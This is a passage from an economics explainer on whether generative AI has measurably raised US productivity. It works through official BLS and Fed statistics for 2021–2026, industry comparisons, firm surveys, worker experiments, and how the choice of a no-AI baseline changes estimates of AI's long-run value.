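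Comparing companies is another way to test the J-curve. Measured productivity should have dipped and recovered first at companies that reorganized first, and those that bought the technology without changing anything should have gained little. Once businesses stop increasing their effort on reorganization, measured productivity growth should catch up with actual growth and then pass it. If that effort levels off and productivity still doesn't improve, the J-curve is the wrong explanation.

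Some researchers have used share prices to estimate hidden investment, on the theory that a company worth far more than its buildings and machines must own something else of value. This method would provide only weak evidence about AI at the moment, because whether AI companies' shares are worth their price is part of the debate.

### From one task to the whole economy

Growth accounting looks backward. To estimate what a technology could add in future, economists often start from studies of particular tasks and scale them up with a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In its simplest form, Hulten's theorem is:

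TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's costs affected × average saving on those costs

Baily and colleagues cite a study in which an AI assistant made call-center workers 14% more productive, which cuts the labor cost of each call by about 12%. If such work made up 1% of the economy's costs, the assistant would raise TFP by 0.12% once every call center used it. AI that saves 15% on tasks making up 20% of all costs would raise TFP by 3%, or 0.3 points a year if it takes ten years to spread. After that, growth returns to its earlier rate, though output stays 3% higher. Some of the best-known forecasts of AI's effect on the economy also multiply cost savings by the affected tasks' share of costs.

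An industry's TFP growth is weighted by its sales divided by the economy's output. These weights can add up to more than 100%, because some industries sell to others. In the late 1990s chip makers' sales were 0.9% of American business output, but their TFP was growing by 45% a year, so by Oliner and Sichel's estimate they added 0.41 percentage points to annual TFP growth. When chip makers need fewer workers and machines to make the same number of chips, the rest of the economy can use the workers and machines that this frees up.

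The theorem is exact only for small changes in an economy where prices reflect costs. The factories that Hornbeck and Rotemberg studied did not meet the second condition, because their products were worth much more than their inputs.

The first does not hold for large changes, because they alter the shares. For example, a consultant might spend five hours writing each report and five hours checking it. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, a report takes five and a half hours. If AI then halves the writing time again, the consultant saves 15 minutes, or less than 5%. An economist who still used the original 50% share would expect a saving of 25%. Checking now takes up most of the time, so faster writing saves little. It may save even less in practice if the finished report has to wait a week for a client's lawyer.

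Shares can also rise. As computers got cheaper, businesses found so many new uses for them that hardware's share of income rose from 1.0% in 1974–1990 to 1.8% in the late 1990s. A forecaster using the old share would have predicted only a little over half of hardware's later contribution.

A technology's small share of costs doesn't prove that an economy could easily do without it. If electricity makes up 2% of an economy's costs, a 10% increase in the cost of generating it lowers output by about 0.2%. But losing all electricity would lower output by far more than 2%, because electricity is essential.

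The formula also leaves out products that didn't exist before. For the first computers, it could have measured the savings from cheaper bookkeeping but not the value of video games or cash machines, because they had no existing costs to compare against.

The formula's most important omission may be research. Suppose research costs 3% of GDP and AI makes it 20% cheaper. The formula gives a one-time gain of 0.6%. But if companies keep spending the same amount, they can do 25% more research. If TFP had been growing by 1% a year and discoveries rise in proportion, it would grow by 1.25% a year. After 30 years, TFP would be almost 8% higher than otherwise. This estimate is optimistic if discoveries keep getting harder to make, but even a much weaker effect would eventually exceed 0.6%.

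### Is generative AI a general-purpose technology?

Baily and colleagues compare generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, with three older inventions. The light bulb made people more productive as it spread, but it stopped adding to growth once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo, which generates current, led to further inventions and kept improving, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The microscope made research more productive.

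They call the case that generative AI is a general-purpose technology "compelling", but the evidence for it is uneven. Continued improvement was the easiest part to show. A $299 graphics chip in 2024 had about 50 times the computing power of a $349 chip in 2007, so the price of computing fell by 24% a year. Better methods were also halving the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. Chip prices have risen since then, but AI of a given quality has still become much cheaper, according to Korinek and McKelvey.

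Further inventions came next, such as software that connects AI models to robots and new ways of designing products. Widespread use was the weakest part in 2025. A Census Bureau survey found that about 9% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, while the consulting firm McKinsey found that 72% used it. The Census Bureau surveyed mostly small firms, while McKinsey surveyed mainly large corporations and counted any use, such as in marketing.

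Baily and colleagues also see a strong case that generative AI resembles the microscope. Scientists made up 0.9% of American workers but accounted for an estimated 6.4% of requests to Anthropic's model Claude. This is better evidence that scientists find AI useful than that it helps them discover more. Early versions of the paper cited a study that seemed to show AI greatly speeding up the discovery of new materials, but the university of the study's author later questioned it. AI systems have become much better at research since the paper came out, so this part of the case is probably stronger now.

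General-purpose technologies vary widely in how much they add to growth and when, so classifying AI as one does little to predict its contribution in any given year. Steam added less than 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in its best two decades. Computers added several times as much in the late 1990s, about half a century after engineers worked out their basic designs.

Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to make productivity grow faster than it would without AI. They also warn that the gains from earlier information technology may be running out. If that technology's contribution to annual productivity growth falls by 0.3 percentage points while generative AI adds 0.3, the statistics will show no change in growth, even though growth would have slowed without AI.

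## Has AI raised US productivity so far?

American businesses outside farming produced 2.4% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Output per hour grew by an average of 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. AI may account for some of the difference, but the official data can't yet distinguish an AI effect of zero from one of half a percentage point a year.

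### What the official figures show

The annual averages below come from *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which calculates output per hour.

| Year | Output | Hours worked | Labor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| 2022 | 2.5% | 4.0% | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

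BLS soon cut the 2025 figure to 2.1%, as Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported.

Whether this counts as a boom depends on the starting year. From 2023 to 2025, productivity grew by an average of 2.4% a year, far above the pre-pandemic rate. Starting in 2022 instead, the average is 1.4%, slightly below that rate. Companies added staff much faster than they increased output in 2022, and some of the later improvement was probably output catching up.

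BLS prefers to measure from the end of 2019, when the last business cycle ended, and gets productivity growth of 2.2% a year, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But that period includes 2020, when restaurants and shops laid off millions of people in jobs with low output per hour. The layoffs raised average output per hour two years before ChatGPT was released. The five years in the table average only about 1.5%. Even 2.2% is only a return to the average since 1947.

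Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has been weaker. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series also adjusts for utilization, which is how hard companies work their staff and machines. A factory that runs its machines for an extra shift produces more with the same equipment, even though its technology hasn't improved.

| Growth at an annual rate | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
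|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 4.55% | 2.33% | 0.08% | 1.20% |
| TFP | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% |
| Utilization | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% |
| TFP adjusted for utilization | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% |

Over the four quarters, TFP grew by 1.1%, but adjusted TFP fell by 0.4%. American technology surely didn't get worse during the first half of 2026, so the last row must contain a lot of error. The estimates also date from August, before BEA raised its output figures for that half-year. Better output data would probably bring the adjusted figure closer to zero, but not far above it.

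*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) finds that output per hour in American business grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. Investment and higher utilization explain roughly 0.6 points of this 1-point speed-up, as their combined contribution nearly doubled to 1.3 points. Total factor productivity grew by 0.7% a year, only 0.2 points faster than before, compared with 2% a year during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004.

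Some of the investment is in AI, so AI may already have raised labor productivity through capital deepening. But if AI were helping people get much more done with the same equipment, the gain should eventually appear in TFP.

### Why output per hour can rise without better technology

Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, but a similar surge a year earlier did not last. BLS estimated in March 2026 that productivity growth was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.8% in the fourth. On the San Francisco Fed's measure, growth almost stopped in early 2026.

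BLS first estimated productivity growth in the latest quarter at 3.6%, with output growing by 3.7% and hours by 0.1%. A month later it raised the estimate to 4.9%, mainly because BEA had revised GDP up. Klein (2026) points out in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that output per hour combines data on spending and incomes, on prices, and on hours, and that statisticians revise all three.

Productivity growth depends as much on hours worked as on output. In March 2026 BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left output unchanged. This revision and the first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 together raised the estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

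Immigration may have distorted those revisions. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* explains that many companies include unauthorized immigrants when they tell BLS how many people they employ, but leave them out of their state unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. BLS uses the insurance reports to correct its employment figures every year. If a builder employs 100 people and its insurance reports cover 98, its output per hour looks about 2% higher than it is. Productivity growth is still correct if the number of missing workers stays the same, but if that number rises from 2 to 3, the company appears to have become 1% more productive.

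Job growth has also been unusually slow. Reuters reported that employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter. Matthew Martin of the consultancy Oxford Economics said in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that the labor force was growing slowly and that growth in total hours was slowing too. Productivity rises by definition when output grows faster than hours, but this doesn't explain how companies produced more.

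Companies might be using AI, or they might have asked their existing staff to work harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers another explanation. Companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and have since let their staffing return to normal. That change raises a company's productivity only once.

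Low hiring can also hold productivity down. Nicole Cervi, an economist at Wells Fargo, told Marketplace that people who change jobs often find work that suits their skills better, but few people are changing jobs.

### Brynjolfsson's argument

Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the productivity J-curve, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the AI take-off was finally visible. BLS had just cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026), but the economy had kept growing. From this he calculated that productivity had risen about 2.7% in 2025, compared with 1.4% a year over the previous decade. He concluded that the United States was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, when businesses begin to benefit from years of reorganizing and learning.

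Some former doubters now accept the argument. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, that the latest national data showed signs of gains from AI and that Jason Furman now agreed with Brynjolfsson.

The figures have since become less favorable. Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* quotes Brynjolfsson's article as saying that GDP grew by 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025, but BEA's latest estimate is 0.2%. Business output, which these productivity figures are based on, grew by 1.5%. BLS now puts productivity growth in 2025 at 2.1%, or 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Both rates are still well above 1.4%, but they leave less growth that could be attributed to AI.

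Even if the 2.7% had been right, it would not have shown that AI made productivity grow faster. AI explains the timing poorly, because productivity grew most in 2024, when fewer companies were using AI than in 2025. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that the growth could have come from spending on AI infrastructure rather than from people using AI, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. He cautioned that confirming the trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

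Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, a research group at Yale, thinks it is too early to see much effect on productivity. She told Quartz in 2026 that the data were "really, really noisy" and that only about 20% of firms were using AI in their operations. In her view, people are slow to change how they work, so no new technology could spread as fast as AI's boosters expect.

Klein questioned whether productivity growth had accelerated at all. In August 2026, by his calculation, output per hour was about 2% higher than a year before, a rise only slightly above the 2004–2019 trend. That trend is higher than the usual pre-pandemic average of 1.5% partly because it includes the end of the computer boom. Newer data have weakened his argument, as BLS raised its second-quarter growth figure from 1.4% to 2.1% and growth was strong in the third quarter. His other objection still applies. Output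 per hour can rise because workers have more machines, more experience or cheaper materials, or because they are working harder.

### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

Comparing industries avoids some of these problems. A recession or a change in immigration policy affects many industries, while AI should help a law firm more than a restaurant. If AI is raising productivity, the gap between heavily exposed industries and the rest should be widening.

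Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve made this comparison in July 2026. They sorted industries by how much of their work AI could plausibly affect:

- High exposure: information, finance, and professional and business services.
- Medium exposure: manufacturing, wholesale and retail trade, education and health.
- Low exposure: construction, utilities, transportation and warehousing, leisure and hospitality.

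Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed group, but it was already doing so before companies had AI tools. All three groups have roughly kept to their earlier trends. The economists read this as a sign that the gains from individual uses of AI are not yet raising overall productivity growth.

Li also found little sign of an AI effect when comparing each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 with its contribution between 2006 and 2019. Census Bureau surveys show that professional services, information, finance and education use AI most. Professional services' contribution rose more than other industries' did, as one would expect if AI were helping, but the contributions of the other three did not increase.

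The information industry, which includes software companies, should be among the first to benefit from AI. According to Horwich, its output per worker jumped sharply in 2023, fell for four quarters, and then recovered in 2025, though the recovery was within the range of the past 20 years. The jump came in the year after ChatGPT appeared, but few companies could have reorganized their work that quickly. The industry makes up about 6% of GDP, so an extra 5 percentage points of productivity growth there in a year would add about 0.3 percentage points to national productivity growth.

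These comparisons could miss a real effect. Statisticians often estimate the output of service companies from their revenue, so if an accounting firm uses AI to work faster and cuts its fees, its measured output may fall unless the price index captures the cut. The grouping of industries may also be wrong. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that researchers' many measures of exposure often disagree. Workers in some occupations make little use of AI even though it could do a lot of their work, and grouping errors like this make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

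### What companies report

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms were using AI, but more than 80% of firms reported that it had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

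Baslandze and colleagues found more positive results in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives. On average, the executives reported that AI had raised labor productivity in 2025, especially in finance and highly skilled services, and they expected larger gains in 2026. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because the average gain can be positive even if most firms have gained nothing.

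RIETI, a Japanese research institute, published a column on what appears to be the same survey, comparing the productivity gains that executives reported with the gains implied by AI's effects on their revenue and staffing. For example, if an executive reports that AI made workers 3% more productive, raised revenue by 1% and left employment unchanged, the reported gain is 3% and the implied gain is 1%. The reported gains were larger than the implied ones. The column attributes the difference to extra output that hasn't been sold yet and to quality improvements that don't always bring in more money. The executives may also have been too optimistic about a technology they had just paid for.

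Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Gimbel's 20% is about twice what the Census Bureau found in 2025, but part of that rise is probably because the bureau changed its question late that year, from whether a business used AI to produce goods or services to whether it used AI in any business function. According to Horwich, nearly 90% of companies told McKinsey, which surveys mainly large corporations, that they were using AI in 2025. Soto and colleagues also report that large firms generally use AI more, so the share of workers whose employer uses it must be higher than 20%.

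A firm counts as an AI user whether one employee asks a chatbot to polish an email or AI agents write most of its software. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled their output in that time, they would gain the equivalent of 1.5 hours of work, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

According to Fortune, Torsten Slok wrote in February 2026 that there was no sign of AI in the profit margins or earnings forecasts of large companies outside the "Magnificent 7", the seven biggest technology stocks. In October, Apollo's newsletter put AI's payoff outside the tech sector at zero.

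Profits can stay flat while productivity rises. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million a year for an AI service and saves $1 million in wages. Its profit doesn't change, but it handles the same number of claims with fewer hours of work. Or, if AI lowers every insurer's costs, competition could force them all to cut prices until customers get the whole benefit. Slok's finding is still some evidence against large productivity gains, because the first companies to become much more productive would normally earn higher profits until their competitors caught up.

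### Experiments with workers

The best evidence that AI can raise productivity comes from studies that compare people who have an AI tool with similar people who don't.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The newest and least skilled improved by around 30%, while the best agents got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant used an early version of the GPT models, and the company began introducing it in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

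Cui and colleagues (2026) combined three experiments, run mostly in 2022 and 2023, with a total of 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large manufacturer. The companies gave a random selection of them GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggested the next lines of code. Those developers completed about 26% more tasks, though given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from roughly 6% to 46%.

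An experiment with more recent tools had the opposite result. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random when they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterward believed it had made them about 20% faster. This was a small group doing an unusual kind of work, but their misjudgment is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

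AI has changed a great deal since these experiments. Soto and colleagues use another measure from METR, the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. As of mid-2026, that length had been doubling every several months. The customer support assistant suggested a sentence and the coding tool suggested a few lines of code, while current agents can carry out whole projects. An experiment takes months to run and longer to publish, so the most careful evidence is about tools that many companies have already replaced. That evidence probably understates how much AI can help a programmer now, though it may overstate how much AI helps the average worker, because researchers chose jobs that seemed well suited to AI.

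### Where the saved time goes

Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, tried to get from individual workers to the whole economy. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans and asked users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The calculation for late 2024 went roughly as follows:

1. People who used AI at work saved an average of 5.4% of their hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week.
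2. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4% of hours.
3. With a standard model of how labor and capital produce output, this would make the economy about 1.1% more productive.

Using data from August 2025, the same economists estimate a total gain of up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release almost three years earlier, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

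The estimate assumes that workers correctly judge how much time they save and use that time to produce something. The METR experiment casts doubt on the first assumption. The second fails if, for example, an employee finishes a report an hour early and takes a longer lunch. The employer pays for the same hours and gets the same output, so productivity doesn't change. If the employee spends the hour improving the report, the client benefits, but measured output rises only if the client pays more or statisticians adjust for the better quality.

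Danish government records are consistent with AI saving workers time but having little further effect. The International Center for Law and Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* describes a study of 11 occupations in which AI could do much of the work. AI use became widespread in these occupations but had essentially no effect on wages or hours. Workers could still have been producing more for the same pay, which these records wouldn't show.

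Bottlenecks also limit the benefit. Soto and colleagues note that experiments usually measure a single task, such as writing code, while a company's output depends on everything that has to happen before a customer pays. If programmers write code faster, the company also has to hire more testers or automate the tests, which takes time and money. Fitting AI into a company's systems can also be expensive, and economists have little data on that cost.

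### Could the data distinguish half a point from zero?

We test for a gain of half a percentage point a year because it is close to what the time savings imply and what executives expect. In the table below, the pre-pandemic averages show what the data would look like if AI had no effect and nothing else had changed. The industry row assumes that industries highly exposed to AI produce a third of business output and receive the whole benefit, so their productivity has to grow 1.5 points faster to add half a point overall.

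| Evidence | AI adds nothing | AI adds half a point a year | Actual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth | About 1.5% | About 2.0% | 2.1% in 2025, 2.4% in the year to Q3 2026 |
| TFP growth, adjusted for utilization | About 0.5% | Up to 1.0% | 0.7% a year since 2023, −0.4% in the year to Q2 2026 |
| Growth gap between high-exposure and other industries | Same as before | 1.5 points wider | Little changed |
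| Firms' reports for the past three years | No effect | About 1.5% in total | No effect at over 80% of firms |

Labor productivity fits a half-point effect from AI better than no effect, while the evidence from industries and firms fits no effect better. Growth in total factor productivity since 2023 is between what the two would predict, but in the latest year it is below both. An effect of one or two tenths of a point would be compatible with nearly all of this evidence, and it is more plausible than exactly zero because some workers clearly get more done with AI.

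More data of the same kind won't settle the question soon. Suppose productivity growth varies by about 1 percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, which is less than it varied between 2021 and 2025. A three-year average then has a typical error of 1/√3, or about 0.6 points, which is larger than the 0.5-point effect in question. Reducing the error to half the size of the effect would take 16 years of data. Three years would probably be enough to detect an effect of 2 points a year. So the figures are already evidence against AI having transformed the productivity of the whole economy, unless something else slowed productivity growth sharply at the same time.

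The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth. With data through 2025, the model gives a 57% probability that the United States is in a fast period based on labor productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP).

The bank's economists then gave the model only the data up to 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The estimated probabilities of a boom were rising but fell short of certainty on both measures. They were higher for labor productivity than for TFP, much as they are now. Economists at the time had even weaker evidence, because the test used data that statisticians have since revised. The similarity is a reason not to dismiss AI because TFP is weak. But it is only one precedent, and the model would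 have produced similar probabilities if productivity had risen for a few years and then slowed again.

Industry data could give an answer sooner, because an effect concentrated in a third of the economy would be three times as large in those industries as in the economy as a whole. A wider gap between finance and construction would also be hard to explain by low hiring or a revision to GDP. Neither Li's comparison nor Soto and colleagues' includes the third quarter of 2026, when productivity surged. Early figures show that manufacturing contributed little to the surge, with output per hour growing at an annual rate of only 0.3%.

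## Is zero growth the right baseline for AI's long-run value?

An economy that produces $30 trillion a year and grows by 2.4% a year will produce about $38.0 trillion a year after ten years, at constant prices. A forecaster who thinks it would not have grown without AI will credit AI with $8.0 trillion of that output. A forecaster who thinks it would have grown by 1.9% a year without AI, to $36.2 trillion, will credit AI with $1.8 trillion. Both expect the same output, but the first values AI's contribution at more than four times as much as the second.

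| Year | Output ($tn) | AI's value if growth would have been 0% | AI's value if growth would have been 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.7 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 33.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 38.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 |

The two estimates for year ten differ by $6.2 trillion, which is growth the second forecaster thinks the country would have had without AI. Over all ten years, AI's contribution totals $42.6 trillion measured against the flat baseline and $9.4 trillion measured against the second forecaster's.

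The baseline matters this much only because both forecasters calculate AI's contribution by subtracting baseline growth from total growth. If they had instead studied AI directly and concluded that it adds half a percentage point a year, the baseline would make little difference. AI would be worth $1.5 trillion in year ten if the economy otherwise stood still, and $1.8 trillion if it otherwise grew by 1.9% a year.

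### What growth has normally been

US income per person has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). At that rate, incomes double every 35 years. Nearly all of this growth came before generative AI existed.

Population growth also raises GDP. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan forecaster, expects the population to grow by 0.3% a year over the next decade (Bove, 2026, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*). If output per person kept growing by 2% a year, GDP would grow by about 2.3% a year.

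CBO itself expects less. Its director, Swagel (2026), in *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, gave the Senate a projection of 2.2% for 2026 and 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. The testimony also divides the growth of potential GDP, the most that the economy can sustainably produce, between the size of the labor force and output per worker:

| Growth per year | Labor force | Output per worker | Potential GDP |
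|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 1974–1981 | 2.4% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 1982–1990 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 1991–2001 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 2002–2007 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 2008–2025 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 2026–2030 (projected) | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 2031–2036 (projected) | 0.4% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. CBO counts workers here instead of hours, so these figures are not the same as the official ones for output per hour. If people work shorter weeks, output per worker grows more slowly.)

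Potential growth has halved since the postwar decades. Slower growth in the labor force and in output per worker contributed about equally to the decline. But even in the worst period for productivity, output per worker rose by 0.7% a year.

CBO's projection of 1.8% annual growth already includes some benefit from AI. Bove reports that CBO expects AI to make output 1% larger in 2036 than it would otherwise have been. That is about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, as Lawder and Cowan (2026) also report. CBO's forecast without AI is therefore about 1.7% a year. In the $30 trillion economy, the extra 0.1 points add about $0.35 trillion to output in year ten. Comparing CBO's 1.8% with zero growth would instead give $5.9 trillion, almost 17 times as much.

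CBO's estimate of a tenth of a point is probably out of date, because the forecast uses economic information only up to December 3, 2025, and AI has advanced a lot since then. In October 2026, Swagel said that CBO had detected an increase in total factor productivity (TFP), and that its next forecasts, due in early 2027, would incorporate its views on AI and show stronger growth (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). If AI caused the increase, total growth rises but the 1.7% baseline doesn't change, whereas if productivity has improved for other reasons, the baseline rises too.

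Decade-long forecasts are uncertain even without AI. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that GDP in current dollars will grow an average of 2.7% to 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. With inflation at 2%, the bottom of that range would mean real growth of about 0.7%.

The Trump administration expects growth of 3.0% a year, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026). If that forecast is right and the economy would grow 1.7% a year without AI, then AI accounts for at most 1.3 of the 3 percentage points, and less if tax cuts or new factories also add to growth.

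### The best case for a low baseline

The labor force has almost stopped growing. Federal Reserve (2026) estimates show its potential size increasing by 0.04% in 2026, down from 0.75% in 2025. CBO expects the share of people aged 16 and over who work or look for work to fall from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036 because the population is aging. It also lowered its projection of the working-age population in 2035 by 2.4 million from a year earlier, partly because of new limits on immigration. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that Bove cites, estimates that there could be up to 15.7 million fewer workers by 2035 and that annual economic growth could fall by almost a third.

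If growth were a third lower than CBO's 1.8%, it would still be 1.2%. If the labor force stopped growing and output per worker kept rising by 1.3% a year, as it has since 2008, GDP would grow by 1.3% a year. For GDP growth to fall to zero, the labor force would have to shrink by 1.3% a year, a loss of about one worker in eight within a decade.

Slower population growth also reduces GDP growth much more than it reduces growth in income per person. As a baseline for living standards, flat GDP is therefore even more pessimistic than it looks. With the population growing by 0.3% a year, it would leave the average American about 3% poorer after ten years.

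A more worrying argument is that new ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that the productivity of American research halves about every 13 years. In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip had, by their count, come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The US has kept growing by putting more and more people into research, which it can't do forever with a labor force that barely grows.

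But this argument predicts a slow decline in growth. If the number of researchers stopped rising today, the flow of new ideas would take at least 13 years to fall by half. It would probably take longer, because each discovery makes the next one harder, so with fewer discoveries the difficulty would rise more slowly. If TFP growth started at 1% a year, it would still be above 0.5% at the end of the ten-year forecast.

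The economist Robert Gordon argues that the great inventions of the century after 1870, such as electricity, running water and the car, could happen only once, and that nothing since has changed life as much. In 2016 he predicted that output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year until 2040 and output per person by only 0.8%, partly because of an aging population and slower gains in education. Adding CBO's projected population growth to his figure for output per person gives GDP growth of 1.1% a year. Gordon is one of the best-known pessimists about growth and made this forecast before generative AI, so it is a fair example of a low baseline.

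It is harder to dismiss Jones's suggestion that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet may each have kept growth from slowing as the gains from older inventions ran out. All of them transformed American life, yet growth stayed at about 2% throughout. AI might be the latest in the series. If so, growth could stay at 2% with AI but fall well below that without it.

This is a good reason not to assume that growth would have continued at 2% without AI. It doesn't justify a baseline of zero, because no earlier technology supplied all the growth of its time. Computers came closest, but Oliner and Sichel estimate that they supplied only about half of US labor productivity growth in the late 1990s.

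The table below keeps total growth at 2.4% and changes only the baseline.

| Growth without AI | Where the figure comes from | AI's value in year ten ($tn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Flat baseline | 8.0 |
| 1.1% | Gordon's forecast per person, plus population growth | 4.6 |
| 1.7% | CBO's forecast minus its AI effect | 2.5 |
| 1.9% | The example above | 1.8 |
| 2.3% | The long-run 2% per person, plus population growth | 0.4 |

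Zero is therefore easy to rule out, but informed people could defend any of the other four baselines. AI is worth more than ten times as much under the lowest of these as under the highest. Anyone who prefers Gordon's baseline also has to explain how AI could add 1.3 points a year when we can't yet tell from the productivity data whether it adds half a point or nothing.

### Would other technologies have filled the gap?

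Other technologies would have supplied some of the growth in an economy without AI, just as boats would have carried much of the wheat in Fogel's hypothetical America without railroads. The engineers who build AI models would have designed other software, or batteries, or drugs, and investors would have had hundreds of billions of dollars for other projects.

Much of this would have been an older kind of automation. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that improvements in the productivity of capital have driven most past TFP growth. For a given task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have, so the economy gains when machines take over tasks from people. Warehouses and banks were automating tasks long before ChatGPT, and they would have continued.

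How much growth would have continued without AI depends on what counts as AI. CBO's estimate concerns generative AI, so its baseline can include older machine learning, such as software that detects credit card fraud. The economy would have grown more slowly with no machine learning at all. People who make claims about AI's share of growth rarely specify which baseline they mean.

The technologies developed in AI's place would probably have been worth less. Investors chose AI because they expected more from it than from the alternatives, and if ideas are getting harder to find, the next-best project may be much worse. AI also has no obvious substitute in research, since a technology like a better battery doesn't help anyone design a vaccine. If AI mainly speeds up discovery, other technologies would have filled less of the gap, and the right baseline is closer to Gordon's than to the long-run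 average.

### Forecasts of AI's gain and forecasts of total growth

Most economists who forecast AI's long-run effect avoid the problem of the baseline by estimating the gain directly. The usual method applies Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the share of costs that AI affects by the average saving. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it in a paper published in 2025, roughly as follows:

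1. AI could do or help with about 20% of the work in the economy.
2. Using it would be profitable within ten years for a little under a quarter of that work, or almost 5% of the economy.
3. Costs there would fall by about 15%.

Multiplying these gives a TFP gain of about 0.7% over the ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise somewhat more because companies would also invest more.

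All three inputs reflect what people knew in 2023 and early 2024. The savings come from experiments with early chatbots and writing tools, while current AI agents can carry out whole projects. If AI could now help with 40% of the work, half of that were profitable, and costs fell by 30%, the same formula would give a gain of 6%, more than eight times Acemoglu's. These numbers are only an illustration, but his estimate grows quickly if AI improves in all three respects at once.

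Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did something similar in 2024. They put different values from the research into Acemoglu's formula and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. They also calculated that if AI follows the pattern of electricity in the 1920s or information technology around 2000, productivity growth will be 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year higher for a decade.

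The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted in September 2025 that AI would make GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 and almost 3% larger by 2055. It expects AI's boost to annual growth to peak at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then nearly disappear, because most companies that can use AI will already be using it.

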